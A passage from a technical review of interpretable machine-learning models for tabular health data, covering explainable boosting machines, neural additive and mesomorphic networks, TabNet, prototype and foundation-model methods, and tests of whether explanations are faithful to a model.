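3. Fit a very small decision tree to the residuals using only the first column, and add a small fraction of its output to that column's scores.
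4. Update the predictions and residuals, do the same for the next column, and keep cycling through the columns until accuracy on held-out people stops improving.
5. Freeze the curves and use a quick test called FAST to rank all pairs of columns by how well they match the remaining residuals.
6. Run the same loop on a grid of scores for each of the best pairs.
7. Repeat the procedure on resampled versions of the data and average the scores.

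The result is a set of lookup tables. To make a prediction, the software finds the person's bin in each table and adds up the scores. *Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM)* lists the R version's defaults as up to 1,024 bins per column, 16 resampled versions and a learning rate of 0.04, which sets the size of each correction. CRAN's *Package {ebm}* gives a maximum of 25,000 rounds, but training stops early after 100 rounds without improvement.

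The corrections are small so that one column's score does not absorb the effect of a correlated column. In the example risk model, everyone starts at 7.3%. The average residual is then +7.1 percentage points for people aged 60 or over and −4.8 for younger people, so the first correction slightly raises the score for older people and lowers it for younger ones. If the first correction were instead a full-sized step for blood pressure, its log-odds coefficient would be about 1.1, which includes part of the effect of age. With small steps, the age scores soon account for that part, and the blood pressure score settles near 0.5.

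InterpretML's *EBM Internals* describes one reserved bin for missing values and another for values that did not occur in training. In the Louisiana survey, the 18% who did not know or would not give their income would get their own score, so the analyst would not have to guess their incomes but would have to convert codes such as 77 and 99 to blanks first. By default, the software keeps the missing bin separate from the others. According to InterpretML, placing it beside the lowest values can let missing answers and low values distort each other's scores.

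The score for a missing answer describes the people who did not answer, not the answer they would have given. This makes some data problems easy to see. In a diabetes model, for example, the blank bin for age at diagnosis would have an extremely low score, which would expose the leakage. But the meaning of a blank can change between surveys. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, found that two of the questions they used moved to optional state modules between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System. In 2022, a blank usually meant that a person had not answered, but in 2023 it often meant that the state had not asked. They excluded such questions when testing their 2022 models on the 2023 data.

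### The pneumonia models

In the mid-1990s, a project at the University of Pittsburgh tried to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 hospital patients, about 11% of whom died. The researchers used each model to select a given share of patients as likely survivors, then counted how many of them died. When the share was about 30%, fewer than 1.5% of the selected patients died, whichever model was used.

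The neural network had eight hidden units and about 600 weights. It did well, but for every share from 10% to 60%, all eight error rates were within one percentage point of each other. The researchers estimated that distinguishing another method from logistic regression would take about 450,000 test patients on average. They also considered it a weakness that nobody could easily inspect what the network had learned or add medical knowledge to it.

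The network's advantage appeared larger on a second dataset. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) compared models that predicted death, severe complications or certain intensive care admissions. An average of ten networks had an AUROC of 0.863, compared with 0.774 for logistic regression, a margin that Caruana and colleagues later described as wide. But the same regression method had reached 0.828 with 1,200 training patients and did worse with 1,601, which the researchers thought might be due to how it selected variables. A rule-based model reached 0.851, not significantly worse than the networks.

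In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995), Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues wanted a rule-based model simple enough for a doctor to work out on paper. One of their rules classified patients with a systolic blood pressure below 60 as high risk. According to Caruana and colleagues, the rule learner also produced a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

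That pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk of death below that of the general population. Neither the 1995 paper nor the 1997 comparison prints the asthma rule, so the story depends on the 2015 account, though its lead author, Caruana, had been on the original team.

The rule was dangerous because doctors would have used the model to decide which patients to send home. All the patients in the first dataset had been in hospital, so this use required the assumption, stated by Cooper and colleagues (1997), that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Patients with asthma had a low risk because of their hospital care, and sending them home would have taken that care away.

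The team had little doubt that the network had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed this by removing the asthma column or retraining without those patients, but they had no way to know what else the network had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might have received more aggressive treatment too, and doctors following the network's predictions might then have sent them home. The team therefore used logistic regression, even though it was less accurate. The regression had learned that asthma lowered risk too, but the researchers could see the coefficient and change it.

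Caruana and colleagues returned to the first dataset with an additive model of the kind that EBMs reimplement. It had 56 terms, one for each of the 46 columns and ten for pairs of columns. Its AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. They did not include a network in this comparison, but they put the old network's lead over regression on these data at about 0.02, which would make the network about as accurate as the additive model.

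The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, possibly because those patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The original team had readable models but had not noticed the last two patterns. Readable models make such problems easier to find, but someone still has to examine the right term and question it.

The curves also showed that the hospital data used zero for both normal and missing results. In the heart rate graph, 91% of patients were at zero and none were between 40 and 120. Blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, also had a low-risk score at zero, probably because doctors had not ordered the test for patients who looked well.

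### Editing a curve

A doctor can repair the asthma term by deleting it or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it leaves the average log-odds unchanged, because Caruana and colleagues centre every term to average zero over the training data, but it also assumes that asthma makes no difference. They believe that asthma patients have a much higher risk without hospital care. A doctor cannot estimate how much higher from the data, which include no patients treated at home, so the new value has to come from medical knowledge.

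Deleting a term also leaves the same information in correlated columns. Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured this with an EBM that predicted reported heart attacks about as accurately as a neural network. With one threshold for everybody, it detected 75.4% of women's heart attacks and 89.0% of men's. The gap averaged 12.8 percentage points over five runs. When they deleted every term involving sex, a gap of 4.3 points remained because other columns also differ between men and women. Weakening the sex terms and giving each sex its own intercept reduced the gap to 1.0 point.

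However, setting a different threshold for each sex reduced the gap to 1.3 points, which was statistically no worse. This method also works for models that nobody can read. Both remedies widened the difference between the sexes in the share of flagged people who had had a heart attack, from 3.8 to 7.0 points. The main advantage of editing the curves is that other people can see and reverse each change.

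### Different curves with the same predictions

If two columns are perfectly correlated, the data cannot determine how to divide an effect between them. Suppose that everyone aged 60 or over (A = 1) had high blood pressure (H = 1) and nobody younger did. Each person would get the same prediction from 1.5A + 0.5H, 2A and A + H. But a reader would conclude from the first that age matters more, from the second that blood pressure does not matter, and from the third that they matter equally.

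Real columns are rarely identical, but how the model divides credit between similar columns can depend on very few people. Suppose age and blood pressure disagree for 2% of respondents. In a survey of 5,000, that is 100 people, and with a risk of about 7%, only about seven of them would have the disease. Those seven cases would largely determine which column gets the credit. Caruana and colleagues point out that adding or removing a column and retraining would also change the curves of correlated columns.

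InterpretML explains that cycling through the columns reduces the effects of correlation. If two columns are identical, the loop splits the credit between them almost equally, which is a reasonable convention but not evidence about either column. The split would be similar in nearly every resampled dataset, so the error bars around the two curves could be narrow even though many other pairs of curves fit equally well. The error bars show only how much this procedure's results vary, and do not cover the curves that another procedure would have produced.

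Interactions cause a similar problem even without correlated columns, because the model can move part of an effect from a pair term into the single curves. These three versions of the example risk model have the same blood pressure term and make identical predictions:

| Coefficient for age | Coefficient for smoking | Pair score: neither | Pair score: smoker only | Pair score: older only | Pair score: both |
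|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1.62 | 1.04 | 0.048 | −0.192 | −0.072 | 0.288 |
| 2.10 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |

The constant is −4.048 in the second version and −4 in the others. The age coefficient is the effect of age among non-smokers in the first version, the population average effect in the second and the effect among smokers in the third. All three versions are correct, but a reader who looks only at the age curve cannot tell which effect it shows.

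Only the second version meets the requirement that the pair scores average zero among smokers, non-smokers, older people and younger people separately. Requiring each term to average zero overall would allow all three versions, because the analyst can centre each one by adjusting its constants. An EBM tends towards the second version because it fits the single curves first and freezes them, so they capture as much as they can before it fits the pair terms.

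The constraint also makes the curves depend on the population. If half the people smoked instead of a fifth, the age coefficient would be 1.80, although the function would be the same. Survey weights matter for the same reason. If people aged 60 or over were 60% of the respondents but 40% of the population, the unweighted smoking coefficient would be 1.16 instead of 1.04. A reader can avoid these ambiguities by adding the pair term back and reporting the effect of smoking for each age group, which is 0.8 for younger people and 1.4 for older people in every version.

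### More terms than a person can follow

Anyone with an additive model's lookup tables can reproduce every prediction exactly by hand. Understanding the model also means being able to say, without calculating, roughly how it treats different kinds of patients and where it is likely to go wrong. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, names logistic regression and decision trees as the standard examples of interpretable models, but adds that a reader may not be able to grasp a tree as a whole if it has too many variables or branches. He also reports Cynthia Rudin's argument that people should use interpretable models for consequential decisions.

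The rule-based models in the 1997 comparison had between 90 and 427 rules. A reader could understand any single rule, but when rules disagreed about a patient, the software added up the strengths of the rules on each side, so predicting the outcome required checking every rule that applied. The logistic regression with the fewest variables used nine columns and had ten parameters, and the researchers had already begun converting it into a paper version.

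Caruana and colleagues' second additive model, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, was too large to read in full, with 3,956 columns and 4,456 terms. They showed only the six terms that raised the prediction most for each of three patients. The terms' scores are exact, which SHAP values for a network usually are not, but the list has some of the same problems as a SHAP chart.

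One patient had a predicted probability of 93%. The six scores add up to 1.49, but the patient's log-odds were almost 5 above average, so the scores account for only about 30% of the difference. Four of the scores are for counts of inpatient visits, ever and in the last 12, six and three months. Each is between 0.21 and 0.31, but together they add 1.11 to the log-odds, which triples the odds.

Experts can also misread a model they built. Caruana and colleagues write that six terms, with a combined score of more than 1.5, triple another patient's odds of returning to hospital. But exp(1.5) is about 4.5, so these terms more than quadruple the odds.

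## Neural networks built to be readable

An explainable boosting machine is readable because each of its terms uses at most two columns. This restriction does not require trees, and researchers have also trained neural networks under it. Other designs let the network combine columns freely and make only its last step readable. These designs keep more of the network's flexibility but leave its earlier steps hidden.

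### One small network per column

Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, replace each curve of an additive model with a small network that receives a single column:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β + f₁(x₁) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

The software trains all m networks together. For each person, with y = 1 for a case and 0 otherwise, it minimises

−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p) + (λ/m) × [f₁(x₁)² + … + fₘ(xₘ)²]

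plus a penalty on large weights. The first two terms are the cross-entropy, which is small when the model gave a high probability to what happened. The last term pulls each contribution towards zero unless the data support it. During training, the software also switches off whole column networks at random, which encourages correlated columns to share the credit.

The weights inside each small network are as hard to interpret as those in any other neural network, but the analyst does not need to interpret them, because the graphs of the m functions and the constant determine every prediction.

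For a yes/no column, the graph has only two points, and the difference between them is a coefficient. A neural additive model trained on the example risk model would therefore closely match the ordinary logistic regression and also miss the interaction. Most telephone survey questions have only a few possible answers, so the extra flexibility matters mainly for columns such as age and weight.

Ordinary networks tend to learn smooth curves, but risks in hospital data sometimes jump. Agarwal and colleagues therefore designed a hidden unit that computes g(eʷ(x − b)), where g is the activation. A slope of 50 needs a weight w of only about 3.9, so training can reach steep slopes easily. *Higher-order Neural Additive Models* (2022) notes that because eʷ is always positive, a unit with a rectified linear activation outputs zero, and learns nothing, for inputs below its threshold b.

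On records from the MIMIC-II intensive care database, the new units produced visibly jumpier curves than ordinary ones, but both versions scored about 0.829. Accuracy therefore gave no reason to believe one set of curves over the other. An average of many such models scored 0.830, compared with 0.832 for an unrestricted network, 0.835 for EBMs and 0.791 for logistic regression. (The paper describes this score as the area under the precision-recall curve, not the AUROC.)

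The curves also revealed missing values, as they had in the pneumonia data. Risk dropped suddenly at 332 for the PF ratio, which measures how well oxygen passes from the lungs into the blood. Most patients had no PF ratio on record, so the researchers had filled in the average, which was 332.

### Pairs of columns

Neural additive models can also include pair terms, and designs differ in how they choose the pairs. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes GAMI-Net, which fits one network per term and considers a pair only if at least one of its columns already has its own curve. That rule would miss Apley's x₁x₂ example, in which neither column has an average effect by itself. NODE-GA²M instead uses trees that can be trained by gradients, each limited to two columns. *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles*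 (2023) selects pairs whose column networks have correlated uncertainty. In records of 14,960 intensive care patients, its model showed a higher risk of death for people with both a high white cell count and a low platelet count.

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) includes every pair of columns in its model. The surface for each pair is exact, but a table with 30 columns has 435 pairs, and hardly anyone would read all the surfaces.

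With even a few pair terms, a prediction no longer splits into one contribution per column. *Interpretability-by-Design* avoids this by giving a column several curves and using a simple rule on the other columns to choose between them. A network can help to find the rules, but the final model is not a network. For the example risk model, the method could use a smoking coefficient of 0.8 below age 60 and 1.4 from age 60 on, and reproduce every prediction without a pair term. The age curve would then show a rise of 1.5 at age 60, but a smoker's log-odds would rise by 2.1 because the smoking curve changes there too. The paper's plots mark these hidden jumps. In a study with 25 participants, they answered questions more accurately from these plots than from heat maps of pair terms.

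### Masks that select columns

TabNet, which Sercan Arik and Tomas Pfister published in 2021, drops the additive restriction. It processes each person in several steps. At step t, it gives every column a mask value between 0 and 1, and the values add up to 1. If Mₜ is the mask and Bₜ a block of network layers, then

dₜ = Bₜ(Mₜ ⊙ x)

where ⊙ multiplies each input by its mask value. The prediction is a linear function of r(d₁) + r(d₂) + …, where r is the rectified linear unit. Training minimises the cross-entropy plus a penalty that makes each mask concentrate on few columns. The reader sees the masks, usually combined into one importance score per column for each person.

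The blocks Bₜ remain opaque and can cancel the masks' weighting. Suppose a single mask gives 0.1 to age, 0.1 to smoking and 0.8 to blood pressure for everybody. The next layer can divide each input by its mask value and then compute the example risk model exactly. The mask would rank blood pressure far above the others, although blood pressure has the smallest coefficient in the model. Masks also have no sign, so they cannot show whether a column raised or lowered the risk. A mask value of zero removes a column from that step, but the column may still have helped determine the mask.

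*Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data* (Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka) compared TabNet's scores with reference Shapley values on three synthetic tasks. The correlations were between 0.07 and 0.13, barely better than random scores, while SHAP applied to another network reached at least 0.97. Part of that gap may arise because TabNet's scores, unlike Shapley values, have no sign.

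### A linear formula for each person

Kadra and colleagues propose a network that writes a new regression for every person. Their interpretable mesomorphic network has two parts. A hypernetwork, which is a network that produces the parameters of another model, reads all of a person's columns and outputs a constant and m coefficients. A linear formula then makes the prediction:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₀(x) + w₁(x)x₁ + … + wₘ(x)xₘ

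Training minimises the cross-entropy plus λ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The reader sees the formula for each person and takes wⱼ(x)xⱼ as the contribution of column j, without choosing a background sample or running a second procedure. On a census table, the whole calculation took 0.02 seconds, compared with 565 seconds for SHAP on an ordinary network of the same type. The hypernetwork that produces the coefficients remains opaque.

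The formula always reproduces the prediction exactly, but so would endless others. For the older smoker with high blood pressure in the example risk model, each of these formulas gives the correct log-odds of −0.6:

| Constant | Age | Smoking | Blood pressure | Sum of absolute values | Log-odds if the smoking input is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| −4.0 | 3.4 | 0 | 0 | 7.4 | −0.6 |
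| −4.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 7.4 | −1.7 |
| −4.6 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 8.6 | −2.0 |

If this person did not smoke, the model's log-odds would be −2.0, so only the last formula predicts the effect of the change, but it also has the largest penalty. The first formula, which suggests that nothing about the patient matters, has the smallest penalty. A formula that puts −0.6 on age and zero on everything else has the same penalty as the first, although it would make old age look protective.

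Coefficients in a logistic regression do show the effect of a change, because they stay the same when an input changes. Here, a change in smoking status also makes the hypernetwork write a different formula. For a numeric column, the slope of the prediction F is

∂F/∂xⱼ = wⱼ(x) + ∂w₀/∂xⱼ + x₁ ∂w₁/∂xⱼ + … + xₘ ∂wₘ/∂xⱼ

The reader sees only the first term. The displayed coefficient equals the slope only if the other terms cancel, and the original training objective does not make them cancel. A doctor can therefore have a formula that gives the exact prediction but is wrong every time it is used to work out how the prediction would change if an input changed.

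Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks Using Local Fidelity Regularization*, found that a mesomorphic network's coefficients can be far from the true slopes even when its predictions are accurate. They simulated an outcome of 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ plus noise. For one test case, the true slopes were 0.67 and 0.90, but the network's coefficients were −0.005 and 0.009, and the constant made up almost the whole prediction. The network's error on new data was close to the lowest possible, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

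### Checking the formula on nearby records

Hammer and colleagues' remedy is to penalise formulas that fail for similar people. For each person x, the software picks neighbours x′ with the same outcome and creates K records part of the way towards them, x̃ = x + α(x′ − x), with α drawn at random between 0 and 1. It then adds a local fidelity penalty to the training objective:

(1/K) Σₖ [F(x̃ₖ) − w₀(x) − w₁(x)x̃ₖ₁ − … − wₘ(x)x̃ₖₘ]²

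F(x̃ₖ) is the full network's output for the new record, computed with a newly generated formula, and the rest is the original person's formula applied to that record. In the table above, the constant-only formula is off by 1.4 for an otherwise identical non-smoker, while the last formula is exactly right. With the penalty, the coefficients in the simulation became 0.66 and 0.91, and the error barely changed. For yes/no columns, however, the new records can include values between yes and no, such as a person who is half a smoker, as the paths of integrated gradients do.

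In June 2026, Hammer and colleagues reported results on XAI-Bench, a set of synthetic tasks with known answers. In the piecewise task, where the outcome changes in steps, the mesomorphic network ranked the variables badly without the new penalty. Its average correlation with the reference Shapley values was 0.34, and the penalty raised this to 0.81.

Kadra and colleagues had earlier reported a correlation of 0.875 for the original network on this task. SHAP's correlation was also lower in the later paper (0.67, compared with 0.991), so differences between the experiments probably explain some of the drop. But the 0.34 had a margin of error of ±0.19 over ten training runs, which suggests that some runs gave much better explanations than others. An analyst who trains only one network would not know whether its explanations were among the better ones.

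The penalty did not improve rankings on the non-linear task. It made the formulas better at predicting the effect of small changes, reducing the benchmark's error score from 0.30 to 0.09, but the correlation with Shapley values stayed near zero. The penalty trains the network to predict the effect of changing an input, which can differ from the input's Shapley value. For example, the older smoker's age has a SHAP value of 0 against a background of older people, although changing it would lower the log-odds by 2.1.

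### Hidden features described by rules

Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, try to make the hidden units themselves readable. They first train an ordinary network with cross-entropy. They then train a sparse autoencoder on the values h in its last hidden layer. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input, and a sparse one does so with only a few active features at a time. Its features are z = r(Mh + b), and its training objective combines the error in reproducing h with a penalty on active features. After retraining the output weights W, the researchers merge the last two linear steps, so the prediction is a weighted sum of features:

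output = WMᵀz

To find out what a feature means, the software collects the people who activate it strongly and searches for a short if-then rule that picks out only such people. Ideally, the rule would describe the feature completely, as "60 or over and a smoker" describes the unit r(A + S − 1) in the first four-unit network for the example risk model.

Real features were harder to describe with rules. In a census table, one feature's rule covered 76% of the 15,294 people who strongly activated it, while another feature's rule covered 24% of those who strongly activated that one. The network also used some features that had no rule. The rules averaged two or three conditions, but a single prediction on the German credit data involved 19 active features. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are post-hoc and incomplete, so readers can see how the network weights and sums its features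 but have only approximate descriptions of what those features represent.

### Comparison with typical patients

Doctors often reason from earlier cases, and prototype networks imitate this. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data*, describe a model called MEDIC that divides each laboratory value into three learned ranges and selects small groups of columns, called parts. A shared network turns each part into a list of numbers e, and the model compares these lists with stored prototypes z. The score for outcome c is a linear function of the distance from each prototype to the patient's closest part:

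score = b_c + Σₙ v_cn × minₚ ‖eₚ − zₙ‖²

The objective adds two terms to the cross-entropy, one that keeps the parts small and one that keeps the prototypes apart. Near the end of training, the software replaces every prototype with a part of a real patient's record, so the reader sees actual combinations of findings.

Some of the learned ranges were sensible. The boundary for albumin, a blood protein, was 3.7 g/dL, close to the clinical limit of 3.5. But the published example shows how little a similarity score can explain. The model ranked one prototype as most similar to a cirrhosis patient, with a similarity of 0.864. Its seven conditions included a liver of normal size, triglycerides of at least 172 and a level of the liver enzyme SGOT between 80 and 144, but the patient had an enlarged liver, triglycerides of 125 and an SGOT of 71. The second-ranked prototype had a similarity of 0.846,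 and the patient met only one of its four conditions.

The model measures similarity between the lists of numbers, not between the conditions readers see, and the network that produces those lists is opaque. The example may also involve target leakage. Five of the 14 prototypes use the number of days since the patient registered, and for patients who died, that count may have stopped at death.

### Foundation models with a readable last step

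A tabular foundation model already has the labelled rows in front of it when it makes a prediction, so it could show which rows mattered. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replace the last layers of the model TabICL with a weighted average of the training outcomes:

p(x) = Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−γ‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖²)

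Here h(x) is the foundation model's internal representation of a person, and γ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. Miftachov and colleagues fine-tune the model with cross-entropy on synthetic tables and do not retrain it for each new dataset. The reader can see which people the prediction came from and how much each counted, but not why the model represents two people as similar. An analyst with survey data could also multiply each wᵢ by the person's survey weight and rescale.

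The list of people can also be very long. Across 55 datasets, the best-performing settings of the formula above spread the weight as widely as an equal average over about 29% of the training rows, which would be more than 1,400 people in a survey of 5,000. Using only the five nearest people lowers accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. But the predicted risk can then only be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on, so it cannot distinguish a 2% risk from an 8% risk.

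Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, produce coefficients instead. Their method, TICL³, fits one linear model to the foundation model's predicted probabilities for the whole table. For each new person, it finds the 400 most similar training rows and fits a second linear model to the remaining errors. The score for an outcome is the sum of the two:

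score = (p₀ + d₀(x)) + (p₁ + d₁(x))x₁ + … + (pₘ + dₘ(x))xₘ

Both fits minimise squared error plus a penalty that sets weak coefficients to zero. Since d depends on the person, the formula has the same limitation as a mesomorphic network's. Eisenberg and colleagues state that a column with a coefficient of zero can still affect the prediction, because it may have influenced which rows the method selected. In a faster variant, all coefficients were zero for 44% of the people in the real datasets, yet their predictions differed.

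In four simulations, Eisenberg and colleagues also tested whether the largest coefficients belonged to the variables that had generated the outcome. On a scale where 1 is perfect, TICL³ averaged 0.54, the best result among the readable models. LIME, applied afterwards to the foundation model, averaged 0.71. A readable model therefore does not necessarily identify the relevant variables better than a post-hoc explanation does, although this test did not measure faithfulness to the model.

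### How accurate these networks are

The health datasets in these studies are mostly small. Karolczak and Stefanowski score MEDIC with the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity, which are the shares of cases and non-cases that a model classifies correctly:

| Dataset | Patients | Decision tree | Random forest | XGBoost (boosted trees) | Ordinary network | MEDIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
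| Cirrhosis | 312 | 0.656 | 0.674 | 0.684 | 0.677 | 0.689 |
| Kidney disease | 158 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 0.733 | 0.743 | 0.745 | 0.738 | 0.737 |

MEDIC did about as well as the other models, and differences of half a percentage point among 312 patients are too small to rank them. On diabetes data from Pima Indians, Miftachov and colleagues' five-neighbour version classified 75.3% of 154 people correctly, ten more people than ordinary nearest neighbours (68.8%). The neighbours it chose were especially alike in blood glucose and body mass index, which are major risk factors for diabetes.

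Readable networks can perform poorly on small tables. Hammer and colleagues predicted who would donate in a dataset of 748 blood donors, and logistic regression had the highest AUROC, at 0.734. The mesomorphic network scored 0.717 with the local fidelity penalty and 0.693 without it. TabNet scored 0.496, no better than guessing. Across their seven datasets, logistic regression averaged 0.820, the mesomorphic network with the penalty 0.818 and TabNet 0.662. TabNet does better with more data. In the published results that Elhadri and colleagues collected, it was within about two percentage points of most other networks on three tables with 10,000 rows or more.

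Mesomorphic networks looked stronger in Kadra and colleagues' own comparison on 35 datasets. They were significantly more accurate than logistic regression, random forests and TabNet, and did not differ significantly from an ordinary network or from CatBoost, a boosted-tree method. Hammer and colleagues chose datasets on which standard methods do poorly, which may explain why their results were less favourable.

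Eisenberg and colleagues made the broadest recent comparison, with 386 evaluations on four collections of datasets and at most 1,600 training rows in each. The table shows average accuracy in per cent:

| Model | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (foundation model) | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| TICL³ | 85.6 | 87.7 | 81.7 | 83.3 |
| Weighted average of training outcomes | 82.6 | 87.5 | 80.6 | 82.5 |
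| CatBoost | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| EBM | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| Neural additive model | 82.7 | 85.9 | 77.4 | 80.8 |
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |

The readable versions of foundation models are now close to the originals in accuracy, and TICL³ is more accurate than boosted trees on all four collections. But accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model predicts rare diseases.

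Neural additive models performed worse than EBMs on every collection. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) also found that they were only marginally better than classical additive models, and worse on some datasets, while EBMs did well. For an ordinary health table, an analyst who wants one curve per column has little reason to prefer networks to boosted trees. But networks are easier to build into larger models. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, used one to estimate how the benefit of COVID-19 treatments varied with patients' blood counts.

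Additive structure may help when new people differ from those in the training data, as they can between survey rounds. Dimitriadis and colleagues removed whole regions from 40 datasets with numeric outcomes, trained models on the rest and tested them on the removed regions. Their model with all pairs lost significantly less accuracy than LightGBM, another boosted-tree method. They did not test changes in how the columns relate to the outcome, which can also happen between survey rounds.

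## Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model

People want an explanation to be simpler than the network it explains. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this simplicity guarantees error. An explanation that matched the network for every possible input would compute the same function, so people could use it instead of the network. If they still need the network, the explanation must be wrong for some inputs. An explanation that agrees with the network 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten. Rudin concludes that people who can't tell whether a given explanation is correct can't trust the explanation or the network.

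### Whether a simpler account can be true

Rudin's argument works for a surrogate that stands in for the whole network, but many explanations describe only part of a model's behavior. In the example risk model, high blood pressure adds 0.5 to everyone's log-odds. That statement is true even though it isn't enough to rebuild the model. It is also true that smoking adds 1.04 on average, but that figure may not hold for an individual patient. Rudin accepts that many methods produce useful "summary statistics of predictions" and objects mainly to calling them explanations.

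The 90% argument is also weaker than it looks, because an analyst can run the surrogate and the network on the same patient and check whether they agree. The rule "aged 60 or over" matched the network's flag for 87.2% of people and disagreed with it only for older non-smokers with normal blood pressure. An analyst who knows this can still use the rule for everyone else.

But an explanation can match a model's outputs while relying on different variables, which is Rudin's best point. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. A surrogate for a disease model could likewise rely on retirement when the network relies on age, and still agree with it for nearly every respondent. To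 find out which column the network uses, the analyst has to change one column, keep the others fixed and see whether the network's output changes.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, concedes that methods such as LIME compute a different function from the network's and match it imperfectly, but denies that this prevents understanding. The ideal gas law treats gas molecules as if they never interacted, yet students still learn from it how pressure, volume and temperature are related. The comparison is fair but limited, because physicists know the conditions under which the gas law fails, while a doctor with a LIME chart usually doesn't know where its formula stops working.

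Sullivan (2024) argues in *SIDEs* that a simplification is acceptable if it distorts only things that made no difference to the result. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution failed this requirement because it assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km while nitrogen from farms travelled much further, which shifted the blame onto farms. Sullivan thinks LIME and SHAP risk similar failures. One check Sullivan proposes is to remove the columns that an explanation treats as irrelevant and see whether the model's decision stays the same.

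### Removing columns and watching the prediction

Most tests of faithfulness work in roughly this way. The deletion test takes a person with a high predicted risk, replaces the column that the explanation ranks first, then the second as well, and so on. If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the record after the top k columns have new values, the score is the average prediction along the way:

Deletion = (1/m) × [F(x⁽¹⁾) + F(x⁽²⁾) + … + F(x⁽ᵐ⁾)]

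A lower score is better, because the prediction should fall quickly when the most important columns are replaced first. The insertion test starts from a record made entirely of replacement values and restores the person's own values in the same order. In this test, a higher average is better.

For the older smoker with high blood pressure, we remove values in the order the explanation ranks them, replacing each with 0. If the explanation ranks age first, smoking second and blood pressure third, the log-odds fall from −0.6 to −2.7, −3.5 and −4.0, an average of −3.40. If it ranks smoking first and age second, they fall to −2.0, −3.5 and −4.0, an average of −3.17. The explanation that ranks age first therefore scores better on this test.

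The result can depend on the replacement value. Many analysts use the column average instead of 0. Suppose again that people aged 60 or over are 60% of the respondents but 40% of the population. With the respondents' average, removing age lowers the log-odds by 0.84 and removing smoking lowers them by 1.12, so the explanation that ranks smoking first scores higher. With the population average, removing age lowers them by 1.26, and the explanation that ranks age first scores higher again. An analyst who forgot the survey weights would use the respondents' average and so choose a different explanation as the faithful one.

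Like shuffling, replacement creates records unlike any in the training data, such as a retired 50-year-old with an 80-year-old's blood tests. The test then partly measures how the network behaves for people who do not exist. For example, the four-unit network that computes the example risk model with r(A + S − 1) gives every real person the same risk as the version that uses r(A + 9S − 9). But when the analyst replaces the patient's smoking status with the population average of 0.2, the log-odds fall by 1.12 in one network and 1.24 in the other. Some researchers avoid this problem by retraining the network without the removed columns, but the resulting score applies to a different network.

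Deletion and insertion use only the order of the columns. An explanation with attributions of 1.8, 1.1 and 0.5 gets the same score as one with 100, 2 and 1. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) introduced a score, infidelity, that also depends on their size. If the analyst subtracts a change I from the record, the attributions φ should predict how much the output falls:

Infidelity = average of [φ₁I₁ + … + φₘIₘ − (F(x) − F(x − I))]²

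Infidelity is zero if the attributions predict every change correctly, but the analyst has to decide which changes to try. The choice can reverse the result, as it does here for the older smoker with high blood pressure:

| Columns set to 0 | Gradient times input (2.1, 1.4, 0.5) | Integrated gradients (1.8, 1.1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0 | 0.06 |
| All eight combinations, including none | 0.09 | 0.045 |

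Gradient times input gives the exact effect of changing one column, but it is wrong when age and smoking change together because it counts their interaction twice. Integrated gradients split the interaction between the two columns, so they give the correct effect for the pair but are slightly off for each column alone. In the second row, the lowest score any set of three attributions could reach is about 0.028.

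*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* also shows that many existing explanations have the lowest possible infidelity for some particular way of changing the inputs. A method can therefore score best in a comparison simply because the test changes the inputs the same way the method does.

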